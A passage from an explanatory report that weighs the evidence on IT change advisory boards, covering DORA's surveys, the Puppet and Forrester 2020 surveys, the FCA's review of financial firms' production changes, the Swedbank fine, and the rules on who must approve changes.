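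The samples were not random. Nobody has a list of everyone who works in software, so the researchers used snowball sampling, inviting their own contacts, advertising on social media and asking people to pass the survey on. DORA acknowledged that its respondents probably came from organisations that already knew about DevOps. Many of them will have heard the case against boards before answering, and a bank with a well-run board and no interest in DevOps would rarely appear. Puppet Labs admitted in 2014 that its sample was not truly random, but was confident that the sample's size and variety made it representative. Variety helps, but size does not correct this kind of bias and only gives a more precise picture of the people who were likely to answer. The 3% margin of error that DORA stated in 2019 means little because the calculation assumes a random sample.

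A bigger difficulty is that companies may introduce approval requirements because their releases fail. Suppose one company's releases failed 20% of the time until it set up a board, which cut the rate to 12%. Another company has a simpler system, no board and a failure rate of 8%. A survey that covers each company only once would compare 12% with 8%, and the board would look harmful even though it prevented two in five failures. If the second company's rate were also 12%, the board would appear to have no effect.

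This is a realistic worry, because DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, and Yates writes that companies sometimes introduce boards after a run of failures. DORA's 2019 model controlled for industry and for whether an organisation had more than 5,000 employees, but not for how often its releases had failed before it adopted the process.

Critics of the research have mainly questioned how it turns correlations into advice. In *Time to decelerate*, sleepyfox (2020) imagines an alien who studies restaurants and finds that Michelin stars correlate with heavy silverware and waiters in tuxedos. Other aliens then open restaurants and buy heavy silverware. sleepyfox also criticises the researchers for not releasing their data. *A review of Accelerate*, by a practising software engineer, calls the method inadequate and the statistical language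 sloppy, but accepts most of the book's high-level recommendations.

In the book's foreword, Martin Fowler raises some of the same doubts. Fowler was chief scientist at ThoughtWorks, which had helped produce the 2014 report. He admired the analysis but wondered how well the sample reflected the wider industry, and wanted other teams to confirm the results by different methods. Puppet studied change approval again in 2020, but it also used a survey. Fowler also worried about confirmation bias, because the conclusions matched what he had long been advocating. The researchers had a similar stake, since Humble's website Continuous Delivery was already arguing in 2010 that making each change less risky was the best route to lighter approval.

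Forsgren and colleagues accept that scepticism about survey data is reasonable, but attribute much of it to badly written surveys and propaganda polls. They used several questions for each concept and tested whether the answers measured the same thing consistently. Surveys were the only practical way to reach thousands of organisations quickly. An experiment would have required companies to risk their profits by joining a control group.

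They also chose their hypotheses from existing theory before testing them, to avoid picking out coincidences. The book's example is that American cheese consumption and deaths from entanglement in bedsheets rose together over a decade, with a correlation of 0.95. They respond to the concern about confirmation bias by saying that science works by stating a hypothesis and then testing it. Forsgren has also pointed to the consistency of the results, saying that in four years of data she had never seen teams gain stability by slowing down.

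This is a good answer to the charge of careless surveying, but it does not address the possibility that failures lead companies to require approval. A well-designed question can measure a board accurately without revealing why the company set it up. The reviewer's complaint about language is fair. Forsgren and colleagues state in the book that they did no causal analysis because they lacked the data for it, but they tell readers to interpret the arrows in their diagrams as "drives" or "impacts", and much of the text uses the same causal language.

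The finding on speed is still fairly secure. It appeared in each publication, and a change that waits for a meeting takes longer to reach users. The surveys also found no evidence that approval lowers the failure rate, but this is weaker support for the claim that approval has no effect. With such broad bands and so little information about earlier failures, the surveys probably could not have detected a moderate benefit. Still, supporters of CABs usually justify the delay by the failures it prevents, and these surveys provide no evidence that it prevents any.

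### What DORA recommends instead

DORA recommends replacing external approval of individual changes with automated checks and peer review, which it also regards as enough for segregation of duties. Pair programming, where two developers work on the same code at the same time, counts as review too. Automated limits can block a change that a colleague has already approved, for instance if it would push storage costs above a set amount. Tests and monitoring should catch other faults early.

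Peer review also takes time. The best performers' lead time rose from under an hour in 2018 to between an hour and a day in 2019, and DORA suggested that heavier code review and approval might be the cause.

The recommendation leaves room for grading changes by risk. In its current guide, DORA lists treating all changes alike as a common mistake and advises teams to flag high-risk changes early so that they get extra scrutiny. ITIL has change classes for a similar reason. The main difference is that DORA wants the scrutiny to happen while developers are still working on the change. It also wants the ordinary process to be fast enough for emergencies, which would leave little need for a separate emergency route. An organisation can check its progress by measuring what share of its low-, medium- and high-risk changes need manual approval, and how long they wait for it.

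DORA advises against adding another approval step after a failed release. The extra step would lengthen the wait and make the next batch of changes larger, and if that batch failed too, managers might add another step.

The CAB would still notify and coordinate teams and settle business trade-offs, such as whether an online shop should launch a new checkout before Christmas despite some remaining risk. DORA reasons that nobody can approve every change individually when teams release continuously, while the need for coordination grows as an organisation becomes more complex. The board would also help teams improve their methods, for example by finding money and expertise for automated testing.

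DORA published no figures on boards that have switched from approving changes to coordinating them. Its surveys covered boards as approvers, so the case for boards as coordinators depends on reasoning and on DORA's experience with large organisations. The reasoning is sound within limits, since a board can see every team's plans.

Yates, who wrote for the blog of the deployment software company Octopus Deploy, warns against abolishing a board overnight, because an organisation without a lighter process may depend on it for its riskiest changes. Yates suggests first exempting changes that a colleague has reviewed, that have passed their tests and that an automated system will deploy, provided the team has stayed within its error budget (an agreed allowance for unreliable service) for the past 30 days. One or two board members could also meet every morning to clear low- and medium-risk changes,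 leaving the weekly meeting more time for high-risk ones.

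## Two later surveys, by Puppet and by Forrester

Two surveys conducted outside the DORA programme in 2020 covered change approval. Puppet, which had helped to run the 2014 survey as Puppet Labs, found that firms with heavy approval had less success with their changes, although some of these firms were the most confident in their process. Forrester, a research and advisory company, found no correlation between sending every change to a CAB and the change failure rate.

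### Orthodox and adaptive approval

Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) is based on answers from 2,415 people in IT, software development and information security. A third were in Europe and 30% in the US and Canada, and a third worked for technology companies. Both publishers had a commercial interest in automation, since Puppet sold server software and CircleCI sold a service for automated testing and release. An outside research firm, ONR, hosted the survey and analysed the data, according to Puppet (2020), but the two companies wrote the report.

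The survey measured two styles of approval. A firm scored high on "orthodox" approval if a committee approved changes, several levels of management had to agree, changes went live only in fixed windows, and the person requesting a change could not install it. It scored high on "adaptive" approval if the team making a change approved it, reviewed the results afterwards, and could get approval in advance by proving the change was safe.

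A firm that followed ITIL's books closely could score high on both styles, because approval in advance is close to ITIL's standard change and ITIL also recommends reviews afterwards. The orthodox measure also combines controls with different purposes. A committee inspects changes, a fixed window helps to coordinate them, and separating requester from installer guards against fraud. If firms with orthodox approval do badly, the measure cannot show which control is responsible.

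### An efficiency score that penalises approval

In the report, 9% of firms with low orthodox approval were highly inefficient, compared with 58% of those with a medium level and 83% of those with a high level. Puppet and CircleCI concluded that heavy approval made a firm nine times more likely to be inefficient.

Much of this result follows from the definitions. The survey counted a process as efficient if the mandatory wait was under two weeks, changes needed only one approval, documentation took little time, the approver had the right skills, and changes worked without having to be backed out. Its definition of orthodox approval included needing sign-off from several levels of management. If an online shop started requiring a second manager's signature, its orthodox score would rise and its efficiency score would fall, even if its releases took just as long and failed just as often as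 before.

Two parts of the score, the approver's skills and the need to back changes out, could have provided independent evidence, but the report publishes only the combined figure. Its overall measure of change management effectiveness has the same problem, because efficiency is one of its three components.

### Four groups of firms

The analysts sorted respondents into four groups by how their firms approved changes and how much they automated testing, deployment and risk mitigation. The percentages below combine "high" and "very high" scores.

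| Group | Approval | Automation | Typical firms | Efficiency | Implementation success | Confidence in the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operationally mature | Orthodox and adaptive | High | Mid-sized, often in energy, finance or manufacturing | 7% | 25% | 73% |
| Engineering driven | Mainly adaptive | High | Smaller, in technology and finance | 75% | About 67% | 47% |
| Governance focused | Mainly orthodox | Low | Larger, in technology, finance and healthcare | 41% | 38% | 29% |
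| Ad hoc | Little of either | Low | Smaller, in technology and education | 82% | 57% | 19% |

Implementation success combines the change failure rate with deployment frequency. Confidence, which the report calls "performance sentiment", covers whether respondents thought their process reduced risk and downtime, spread useful information, let the business move as fast as it needed to and matched scrutiny to risk.

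At both levels of automation, the group with heavy orthodox approval had less implementation success. The gap was about 42 points between the two highly automated groups and 19 points between the other two. Confidence, however, was higher where approval was heavier.

The operationally mature firms had the most automation, the most confidence and the least success. This result is somewhat more credible because Puppet and CircleCI both sold automation and had no interest in finding it. They suggest that these firms value stability above speed, or that people who have put a lot of effort into a process tend to believe it has helped. They attribute the lower confidence of engineering-driven firms to the number of changes those firms make. A firm that makes 500 changes a week with a 1% failure rate still has, on average, one incident every working day.

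That example also shows how the confident respondents could have been right. If the firm fixed each of its 260 failures a year in five minutes, it would lose about 22 hours of service. A firm that released once a month and had three eight-hour failures a year would lose 24 hours. The failure rates are 1% and 25%, but customers would experience almost the same downtime. The measure of implementation success leaves out the length of outages, so it cannot show whether a process keeps services running.

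The respondents' jobs may matter too, since security staff are likely to value controls more than developers do. In the operationally mature group, 37% worked in information security, compared with 5% or less in each of the others. Some respondents may also have tended to agree with whatever the survey asked. That would help explain why the operationally mature group reported high levels of orthodox approval, adaptive approval, automation, manual review and evasion of the rules, which would be an odd combination in a real company. Puppet and CircleCI have a different explanation, that older firms added automation to their existing approval processes.

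Coralogix's *How to Implement Effective DevOps Change Management*, a software vendor's guide to the survey, lists the operationally mature approach under "The Good" and calls the ad hoc approach "how not to do change management", even though ad hoc firms were more than twice as likely to have high implementation success.

### Which results survive

The measure of implementation success does not include approvals, so this result is not circular as the efficiency result is. But approval can still lower the score just by making releases less frequent. A firm whose board doubled the time between releases would score lower even if its failure rate stayed the same. According to the report, operationally mature firms had a lower change success rate as well as less frequent deployment, but it gives no failure rates for any group. The effect of larger batches on failure rates could also explain some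 of the difference in success rate.

Firm size is another possible explanation, as it was for *Accelerate*'s results. Among Puppet's ad hoc firms, 23% of those with fewer than 500 employees had medium or high orthodox approval, compared with 47% of those with more than 1,000, and implementation success fell as firm size increased.

Firm size probably does not explain all of the differences in implementation success. Firms with revenue under $100 million employed 43% of respondents in the ad hoc group and 24% in the governance-focused group. That 19-point difference equals the gap in success between the two groups, so it could explain the whole gap only if every small firm had high success and no larger firm did. Between the two highly automated groups, the share of respondents in small firms differed by 26 points and the success rate by about 42, so even that extreme assumption would not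 be enough. Governance-focused firms also did better than operationally mature ones despite being larger. Industry, the age of the systems and finer differences in size could still matter.

The association between heavy approval and lower implementation success therefore still holds, but it is mainly further evidence that approval slows releases. It is weaker evidence that approval fails to prevent faults, and it does not show that approval causes faults.

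The survey also has some evidence that heavy approval need not delay urgent repairs. Only 14% of operationally mature firms with the most advanced DevOps practices could get an ordinary change into production within a day, but 68% could restore service within a day of an incident, and 75% could fix a critical security flaw within a day. Among comparable engineering-driven firms, 77% could restore service within a day, but only 60% could fix a critical flaw that quickly. The operationally mature firms probably had a working emergency route, which would explain why their urgent repairs were much faster than their ordinary changes.

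### Rubber-stamping and bypassing

In its survey, Puppet asked about two ways of evading approval, rubber-stamping changes and bypassing the process without consequences. Both were common in operationally mature firms, while governance-focused firms tended to follow their own rules. The report gives no percentages for either practice.

A supporter of CABs could therefore argue that the operationally mature group is a poor test of approval, because its approvers often did not do the work. The governance-focused group is a better test because its staff mostly complied. In that group, 38% of firms had high implementation success, compared with 57% of ad hoc firms, which had similarly little automation and much lighter approval.

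Evasion may also result from a slow process. A manager at ServiceNow, which sponsored the survey and sells software for automating approvals, blamed evasion on older processes that keep teams apart. If so, an organisation that responds by requiring another signature might encourage more of it.

Earlier surveys suggest that changes outside the official process were common. Goldin (2015), in *2 Out of 3 IT Pros Put Systems at Risk of Downtime*, reports a survey of 700 IT professionals by Netwrix, a seller of auditing software. It found that 70% of companies made undocumented changes, up from 57% a year earlier. An undocumented change may still have had verbal approval, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many companies bypassed approval.

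Some older research found that enforcement mattered more than the number of controls. SC Magazine's *Go from ‘visibly victimized’ to ‘silently competent’* describes a comparison in which every high performer, and no other organisation, had two controls: monitoring systems for unauthorised changes, and set consequences for people who made such changes on purpose. The IT Process Institute's *Change Configuration and Release Performance Study*, a 2007 survey of 341 IT organisations, found that spotting and responding to breaches of process predicted performance better than many recommended practices.

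The same study found that better performers had clear separation of duties, defined roles and restricted access to live systems. Puppet's survey counted separation of duties as orthodox approval, so its measure may combine a useful control with less useful ones. The IT Process Institute (2007) disclosed in its announcement that the study had sponsors with products to sell. One was Tripwire, whose chief technology officer, Gene Kim, later co-wrote *Accelerate*.

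### Forrester on boards and effective processes

Forrester's *The DevOps Hypothesis Is Sound* (2020) describes a survey of 268 professionals who ran digital systems day to day. Forrester used a random panel, which should reduce the bias from letting DevOps enthusiasts volunteer.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that sending all changes to a CAB, whatever their risk, had no correlation with better availability (the share of time a service is working), business results or the change failure rate. Yet effective change management had one of the strongest correlations with availability in Forrester's research.

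Both can be true because a firm can send every change to a CAB and still assess changes badly. Suppose half of all firms send every change to a CAB, and half of the firms in each group have an effective process. If 80% of firms with an effective process have good availability and 40% of the others do, then 60% of firms have good availability whether or not they send every change to a CAB. Sending every change to a CAB then has no correlation with availability, even though firms with an effective process are twice as likely to have good availability. Effectiveness might come from good tests, small releases or careful attention to the few risky changes, none of which requires a CAB to see every change.

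The strong correlation could also arise because people whose services rarely fail have good reason to call their change process effective, whether or not it prevented any failures. Puppet's operationally mature group shows how far such opinions can differ from other measures. If Forrester relied on respondents' own judgement of effectiveness, its result is weak evidence that improving the process would improve availability.

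Forrester's sample of 268 answers was large enough to make a big benefit from universal CAB review unlikely, but a small benefit remains possible. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and with a sample this size the margin of error around zero is about 0.12. Forrester also tested about 700 correlations and found that roughly 30%, or 210, "turned out to bear fruit". If none of the relationships were real, about 35 would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A correlation among the strongest in the research is unlikely to be due to chance.

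The result on failure rates agrees with *Accelerate*, which also found no correlation between failure rates and having outsiders approve every change. Neither result applies to a board that reviews only risky changes. Forrester's *The 3 Myths Of IT Change Management Are Holding You Back* recommends automation for standard changes and calls the CAB "an excellent instrument" for examining more complex ones, but gives no figures on how well boards do this.

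Forrester also rejects the idea that *Accelerate* disproved the need for change management, because the book's research covered who should approve changes, not whether a firm needs a change process at all. In Forrester's own survey, firms moving to agile methods, which favour small and frequent releases, were especially likely to call their change process essential for coordination.

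## The UK regulator's review of a million production changes

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers more than a million changes that banks, insurers and other financial firms made to live systems in 2019. It draws mainly on firms' records of changes and incidents, whereas the surveys by DORA, Puppet and Forrester relied on people's own accounts of how their releases had gone. The review reports that CABs approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and it questions whether the boards were an effective check. A very good board could have the same approval rate as a nearly useless one, so the rate doesn't prove that boards don't work, although some critics of CABs have treated it as proof.

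### The firms and their records

The review followed a decade of serious IT failures at financial firms. Most firms had told the FCA that their change management was mature, yet they attributed 17% of the nearly 1,000 material incidents they reported in 2019 to changes. The share was 20% in the year to September 2018, according to The Investment Association (2021), a trade body for fund managers.

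The FCA asked 23 firms (eight wholesale firms, eight retail firms and seven insurers) for 18 figures each, including how many changes of each type they had made and how many incidents those changes caused. Four more firms provided complete logs of a year's changes and incidents. The FCA also sent a questionnaire on working methods and an anonymous one for company directors, and held workshops with firms. An earlier pilot, with 2018 data from four firms, had suggested that CABs could do more to reduce risk.

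Records avoid some problems of surveys, but firms still decided for themselves which changes to call major and which incidents a change had caused. With 23 firms to compare, the review could also detect only fairly strong links between a firm's methods and its results, because a correlation has to exceed about 0.41 to pass the usual 5% threshold.

### How often changes caused incidents

The FCA defined an incident as an unplanned interruption to a service, a drop in its quality, or the failure of a component that had not yet affected any service. The definition is broad, and customers noticed only 14% of the incidents that changes caused. The FCA's failure rates appear to be the number of incidents divided by the number of changes. DORA's change failure rate counts failed deployments, so it is not comparable with the FCA's rates.

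The table gives the published figures, with estimates derived from them marked "about".

| Type of change | Changes in 2019 | Incidents caused | Incidents per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | About 860,000 | 13,767 | 1.6 |
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 2,600 | 3.8 |
| All except major | About 790,000 | About 11,200 | About 1.4 |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | About 500 | 1.5 |

The total of 860,000 changes is below the advertised million, and the FCA elsewhere mentions nearly 20,000 incidents caused by changes. The smaller totals probably cover the 23 main firms, and the larger ones probably include the firms that supplied full logs, but the FCA does not explain the differences.

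Major changes are those a firm considers high in risk or impact, and they usually need approval from management and the CAB. Under ITIL, most would be riskier normal changes. About 3.8% of them caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes and about 1.4% of non-major changes, which makes a major change about 2.7 times as likely to cause an incident as any other. FinTech Futures' *More than 90% of UK’s financial firms still rely on legacy tech* misreports the 3.8% as the share of failures caused by major changes. That share was 19%, and major changes made up 8% of all changes. If a board had stopped every faulty major change, about four-fifths of the incidents would still have happened, though perhaps not the worst ones.

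Changes caused 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents and 24% of those that firms classed as high severity. The FCA concluded that failed changes can do more damage than other causes of incidents. When it announced the review, the FCA said it did not expect firms to make changes without any incidents.

The low rate for emergency changes is surprising, because they get less scrutiny and ITIL's older guidance describes them as more likely to fail. The FCA suggested that people may take more care in an emergency. It also pointed out that staff often make emergency changes when an incident is already open, so they may not record a new one if the repair fails. That would make the rate too low, so the figure is poor evidence that shortened assessment is safe. Emergency changes accounted for 3–5% of changes overall but almost 20% at some firms.

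### Which firms had fewer problems

To compare firms, the FCA calculated a "change success rate", a score that combines the number of incidents per change, their severity, how long they lasted and whether customers noticed them. Puppet's measure of success left out the length of outages, so the FCA's is closer to what customers experience.

Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases scored higher. This agrees with DORA's argument about batch size, but these firms differed in other ways too. Among those that deployed at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated deployment, and 89% made some use of microservices, small parts of an application that a team can update separately. They also had less legacy technology, or outdated systems still in use. Such systems are hard to change safely and to release often, so they could explain both the less frequent releases and the lower scores.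 Only 8% of firms had no legacy technology, according to FinTech Futures.

Firms that described more of their development as DevOps had a slightly higher failure rate, although the FCA considered the sample too small to be conclusive. The FCA also considered peer review, which DORA recommends, and manual testing prone to human error, and saw more promise in automated, repeatable checks.

Firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year also had proportionally fewer incidents from changes than firms with newer ones. The FCA took this as a sign that robust governance helps, but age is a weak measure of robustness, because a light process can be as old as a heavy one. Firms also told the FCA that they reviewed their arrangements after studying what had gone wrong, so failures may have led to new governance rather than the other way round, a problem DORA's surveys share.

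Most firms did not track changes made by their suppliers, and the suppliers often failed to announce them. The firms' internal processes could not inspect these unannounced changes. Third parties caused 18% of all incidents reported to the FCA in 2019, and 22% of those incidents came from the third parties' own changes.

### Flight control

FinTech Futures gives the exact approval rate for major changes as 93%. At some firms, the CAB rejected none in 2019. The FCA wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism", and suggested that many boards may act more as "flight control". Such a board would check that two teams were not changing the same system on the same night, and would leave the quality of each change to the people who made it.

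The number of changes makes this plausible. The average firm made almost 3,000 major changes in the year, or about 57 a week. A single board meeting for two hours a week would have had about two minutes for each. Large firms may have had several boards, and members can read the papers beforehand, but few boards could have examined that many changes in depth.

Coordinating changes is also useful work for a board. Firms in every sector told the FCA that the most consistent risk factor in their projects was dependence on other projects, which is largely a coordination problem. A coordinating board would mostly reschedule changes and rarely need to reject one, so its approval rate would be a poor measure of its value.

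Others drew stronger conclusions than the regulator. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) describes a tendency towards "rubber-stamping" and questions the competence of board members. The law firm also suspects that company directors overrated themselves when most said they were confident in assessing risks and approving major changes. Moyle, Traill and Tyndall (2021), in *Implementing technology change successes and pitfalls in financial services*, take the review to suggest that poor governance may partly explain why major changes failed more often. Johnston (2021), in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*, calls CABs "an exercise in risk theatre". Johnston was writing for Kosli, which sells software that automates change controls.

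The higher failure rate of major changes is weak evidence against the boards. Firms sent these changes to a CAB because they were risky, so a higher failure rate could be expected even if the reviews helped. Participants in the workshops blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller ones. The 3.8% rate also covers only changes that firms deployed, so it leaves out any that the boards stopped. Judging the boards would require knowing how often major changes would have failed without them.

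### What a 93% approval rate can show

Suppose boards consider 1,000 major changes, reject 70 and approve 930. At the published rate, about 35 of the approved changes fail. The number of failures the boards prevented depends on how many of the 70 rejected changes would have failed, which is unknown. The table assumes that each failed change causes one incident and that no rejected change goes ahead later.

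| Rejected changes that would have failed | Failures prevented | Failures without the board | Share of failures caught | Sound changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 | 70 | 105 | 67% | 0 |
| One in five | 14 | 49 | 29% | 56 |
| 3.8%, the same as approved changes | About 3 | 38 | 7% | 67 |

The published figures fit the first row, the last row and everything in between equally well. In the first row, the boards prevent two-thirds of failures and never reject a sound change. In the last row, they do no better than chance at picking out bad changes, and they obstruct about 25 sound changes for every failure they prevent.

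A good board should have a high approval rate when most proposals are sound. If 38 of every 1,000 proposed changes were going to fail, a board with perfect foresight would reject only those 38 and approve 96.2%. The boards in the review rejected more than 3.8%. A board that rejected half of all proposals would either be wrong in most of its rejections or be dealing with very careless teams.

The boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend, because they blocked none of the changes that later failed. At a firm with 3,000 major changes and the average failure rate, such a board would have approved about 114 changes that later caused incidents. But a small firm with 50 major changes a year could expect only about two bad ones, and a competent board might miss both or never see them. The FCA does not say how large these firms were.

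A board can also stop a bad change without rejecting it. It can postpone the change, approve it on condition that the team runs another test, or ask a question that leads the team to withdraw it. Under ITIL, the change manager also returns incomplete or impractical requests before the board sees them. If a firm records such a change as approved once the team has fixed it, the approval rate will include cases where the review caught a problem.

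### Deterrence

A board can also prevent failures before it meets. Suppose a bank's payments team plans to replace some software and knows the board will ask how to undo the change. The team rehearses the rollback a week early, discovers that it would lose a morning's transactions, and corrects the procedure. The board then approves the change in two minutes, and its records include the approval but no evidence that the review helped.

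This deterrent effect could be large even if the board rejected nothing, because teams might fix faulty changes before the review and leave fewer to reject. If 80 of 1,000 major changes would fail when teams expected no review, and expecting one led them to fix 42 of those, 38 would still fail. The board could approve all 1,000 and have the failure rate that the FCA found, even though its existence had prevented more than half of the failures.

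The argument is weak because it depends on teams expecting a poorly prepared change to cause them some trouble. A board that has approved everything for a year gives them little reason to expect it, unless its members ask hard questions in front of colleagues. That may be enough, but two minutes per change does not leave time for many questions.

Teams can also respond by avoiding the board, which would undo some of the benefit. They might describe a major change as minor, or save up several changes for a single appearance, which makes the release larger and riskier.

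Even if deterrence works, a board may not need to see every major change. Tax authorities audit a small share of returns, and people fill in the rest more carefully because theirs might be audited. A board that examined one change in ten, chosen at random after submission, might keep much of the effect and would delay far fewer changes. A colleague who reads the code carefully also gives its author a reason to prepare, so the case for outside reviewers depends on whether teams prepare better for them than for each other. The FCA did not measure deterrence, and its figures neither support it nor rule it out.

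### Data that would separate the explanations

Firms could use their existing records of why changes were rejected to learn whether a board was checking quality or coordinating teams. If most of the 70 rejected changes clashed with another team's plans, the board was coordinating, and if most had inadequate tests or no way to reverse the change, it was checking quality. A firm could also compare each rejected proposal with the version that went live to see whether the team had corrected a fault or only added paperwork. The complete logs from four firms may have contained some of this information, but the FCA published no such analysis.

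Independent engineers could estimate the missing number in the table by assessing a mixture of approved and rejected changes without knowing the board's decisions. If they found serious faults in most of the rejected changes and in few of the approved ones, the top row would roughly describe the board.

Evidence can also come from a firm that stops using manual approval. In *Automated Change Management*, Paul (2022) describes how the bank Morgan Stanley approved changes automatically, using data from development work to assess the risk of each one, and reports better delivery and lower risk. Comparing a firm with its own past removes the differences between firms that make the survey results hard to interpret. But a bank that automates approval will often improve its tests and monitoring too, so measuring the effect of automated approval alone would require keeping some similar teams on the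 old process.

An experiment could separate the effect of the board's inspection from its deterrent effect. A firm would randomly assign its less dangerous major changes to three groups. It would tell teams in the first two groups that the board might examine their change, then send only the first group's changes to the board. It would tell the third group in advance that a colleague's review was enough, which would also keep a second person involved where financial rules require one. The first two groups would prepare alike, so any difference in their failure rates would come from the board's inspection. A difference between the second and third groups would come mainly from deterrence.

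If one group of changes failed 3.8% of the time, the firm would need about 600 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a failure rate twice as high in another. The average firm in the review would take a little over seven months to make enough major changes for all three groups. Detecting a rise from 3.8% to 5% would take about 4,600 changes in each group, or almost five years of major changes at the average firm, so several firms would have to pool their results.

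## Swedbank's fine and the legal duty to separate author from approver

In March 2023, Sweden's financial regulator fined Swedbank over a change that had never gone to its change advisory board (CAB). The fine was 850 million kronor, or $81.52 million according to Reuters' *Swedbank receives $82 mln administrative fine over lack of IT control* (2023). The FCA had questioned two years earlier whether CABs were an effective check, and critics dispute whether Swedbank's CAB would have prevented the fault. The law did not require Swedbank to have a CAB, and most rules on change approval require only a second person or an independent approver.

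### A change made around payday

The Swedish regulator, Finansinspektionen, describes the case in its decision, *Remark and administrative fine* (2023). In February 2022 the EU adopted new sanctions over Russia's actions in Ukraine, and Swedbank had until 27 May to report certain information under them. To do so, its staff altered one of the bank's most critical systems on 28 April. An outside supplier had developed the system, which affected 49 important services, including online and mobile banking. Somebody made a mistake when setting the parameters by hand.

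That evening the system stopped about 1.7 million deposits into 1.1 million accounts. Money seemed to be missing from the accounts of almost 960,000 customers, and about 160,000 could not make payments. Swedbank had confirmed the correct balances by early 30 April, but the original fault led to others. The repair work delayed another 2.1 million payments, and some cash deposits were counted twice, so a few customers spent money they did not have. The bank considered the technical faults resolved on 4 May and the crisis over on 11 May.

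Swedbank's own rules required the CAB to approve the change because it fell outside the bank's service window, the period for planned changes. The board's duties included considering how a failure would affect online and mobile banking, and whether the timing clashed with salary payments, but nobody consulted it. Staff also went ahead without a formal change request, a risk assessment or a recovery plan, and without telling the supplier, which had earlier expressed at least uncertainty about the idea.

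### Why the regulator fined the bank

Swedish banks must have satisfactory internal control, which includes mechanisms to ensure that staff follow the bank's procedures. Swedbank admitted that its staff had not followed the change process, but argued that it had still met the legal requirement because its policies were adequate and several layers of staff, as well as external auditors, checked compliance. Finansinspektionen rejected this argument because none of those checks had caught the deviation.

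The breach was therefore a failure to enforce the bank's own procedure. The same reasoning would apply if the procedure had relied on peer review and automated tests that staff could skip unnoticed. The decision is a warning to any firm that does not enforce its approval rules. Puppet's survey suggests there are many such firms, since bypassing the process was common among those with the most approval and automation.

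Swedbank's fine was about 12% of the maximum, which was 10% of the group's turnover, or 7.1 billion kronor. Finansinspektionen gave weight to the bank's importance to the economy, the number of people affected and the effect of a payment failure in a nearly cashless country. Swedbank had also received a warning in 2020 over its controls against money laundering. In the bank's favour, the regulator found no evidence of a prolonged or systematic problem, and the bank was already improving its controls. Finansinspektionen issued a remark, which is a milder sanction than a warning or revoking the bank's licence.

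Swedbank made yearly training on the change process mandatory and began building a function into the system to enforce the process. The system function addresses the regulator's concern more directly, because trained staff can still skip a step if the system lets them.

### Would the board have caught the mistake?

Long (2023), in *This $80m Banking Incident shows that Change Controls don't work*, calls the regulator's position self-referential because Swedbank was guilty of not managing risk as it had promised, whether or not the promised method worked. Long argues that manual approval reduces the number of undocumented changes, but that risks in fully documented ones can "sail through the approval process unnoticed". Like Johnston, Long was writing for the software vendor Kosli.

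Long is probably right about this mistake. Board members reading a summary of a sanctions update probably would not have spotted a wrong parameter, and Finansinspektionen did not find that they would have. But the process could still have reduced the damage. The board might have moved the change away from payday, the supplier might have explained its doubts, and a recovery plan might have shortened the disruption.

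Swedbank told the regulator that skipping the process had probably slowed its analysis and made the effects worse. That is plausible, but a bank that wants to present a failure as an isolated lapse has an interest in saying that its normal process works. Planning would also have brought most of these benefits, and a team can plan without a board, as long as somebody checks that it has done so.

Swedbank's staff did not apply the change controls, so the case cannot support the claim in Long's title that such controls do not work. Long is more convincing in recommending smaller changes, automated controls and monitoring that detects unauthorised changes. Long also asks how many similar changes had skipped the process without causing an outage. Finansinspektionen treated the violation as a single event, but it had investigated only this incident.

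### Why auditors and regulators want formal approval

The case for formal approval depends on more than the average failure rate, because auditors and regulators also care about fraud, accountability, evidence and risks that one team cannot see.

The oldest concern is fraud, and because two people can collude, the protection a second approver gives depends on who chooses that person. Suppose one person in a hundred would knowingly approve a fraudulent change. A developer who can choose among ten colleagues, and knows whom to ask, has about a 10% chance of finding an accomplice. If the review tool assigns someone at random, the chance is 1%. Someone outside the team is more independent still, but a board that reads only a summary of the change will not see a line of code that diverts money. A colleague who reads the code is therefore probably a better defence against this kind of fraud than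 a CAB.

Accountability is a stronger argument for approval by someone senior. At Swedbank, employees assessed, decided on and made the change without involving anyone higher up. A fellow developer can vouch for the code but usually has no authority to accept a risk to a million customers on the bank's behalf. Investigators also need to know who did what. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which contains the technical standard on change management, requires financial firms to limit shared accounts and be able to identify users at all times. According to its preamble, malicious users could otherwise hinder an investigation.

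Auditors can pick a sample of changes and ask for proof that an authorised person approved each one. In *How regulated organizations accelerate through smart approvals*, a vendor's survey of regulated firms, Fleming warns that firms can fail an audit even though they followed the process, because nobody can find the evidence. The risk is greatest when approvals happen in emails or meetings. In the survey, 65% of organisations recorded approvals in their deployment tools and 43% in service management or compliance software. A CAB that keeps poor minutes may therefore leave weaker evidence than a pull request.

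Some risks are also hard to see from within one team. The people updating a bank's sanctions reporting may not know which of 49 services depend on their system, or what else happens on payday, and they suffer little if customers cannot pay their bills. The change failure rate counts the Swedbank incident as one failed deployment, the same as a five-minute fault. The average firm in the FCA's review made almost 3,000 major changes a year. If a board at such a firm prevented one disaster in ten years and nothing else, it would lower the failure rate by about 0.003 percentage points, far too little for any survey to detect. The surveys could therefore miss an important benefit, although nobody has shown that boards provide it.

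### What the rules require

Five sets of rules come up often in discussions of change approval. Only NIST's requires anything like a board.

| Rules | Who must approve a change | Is a board compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| EU resilience act | Not specified | No |
| EU technical standard, Article 17 | A function independent of those that request and implement the change | No |
| PCI DSS | An authorised person; if people review the code by hand, someone other than the author and then management | No |
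| NIST configuration change control | The organisation decides | A designated group must meet and oversee changes, but need not approve each one |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, as auditors apply it | Usually a second person | No |

The EU resilience act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 9, firms must record, test, assess and approve all changes to their IT systems, using a risk-based approach. Management must approve the process, but the article does not specify who approves each change. *ICT risk management*, an unofficial copy of part of the act, includes a separate duty to keep risk management, control and internal audit independent of one another. It concerns how a firm organises its oversight and does not require every change to go to the risk department.

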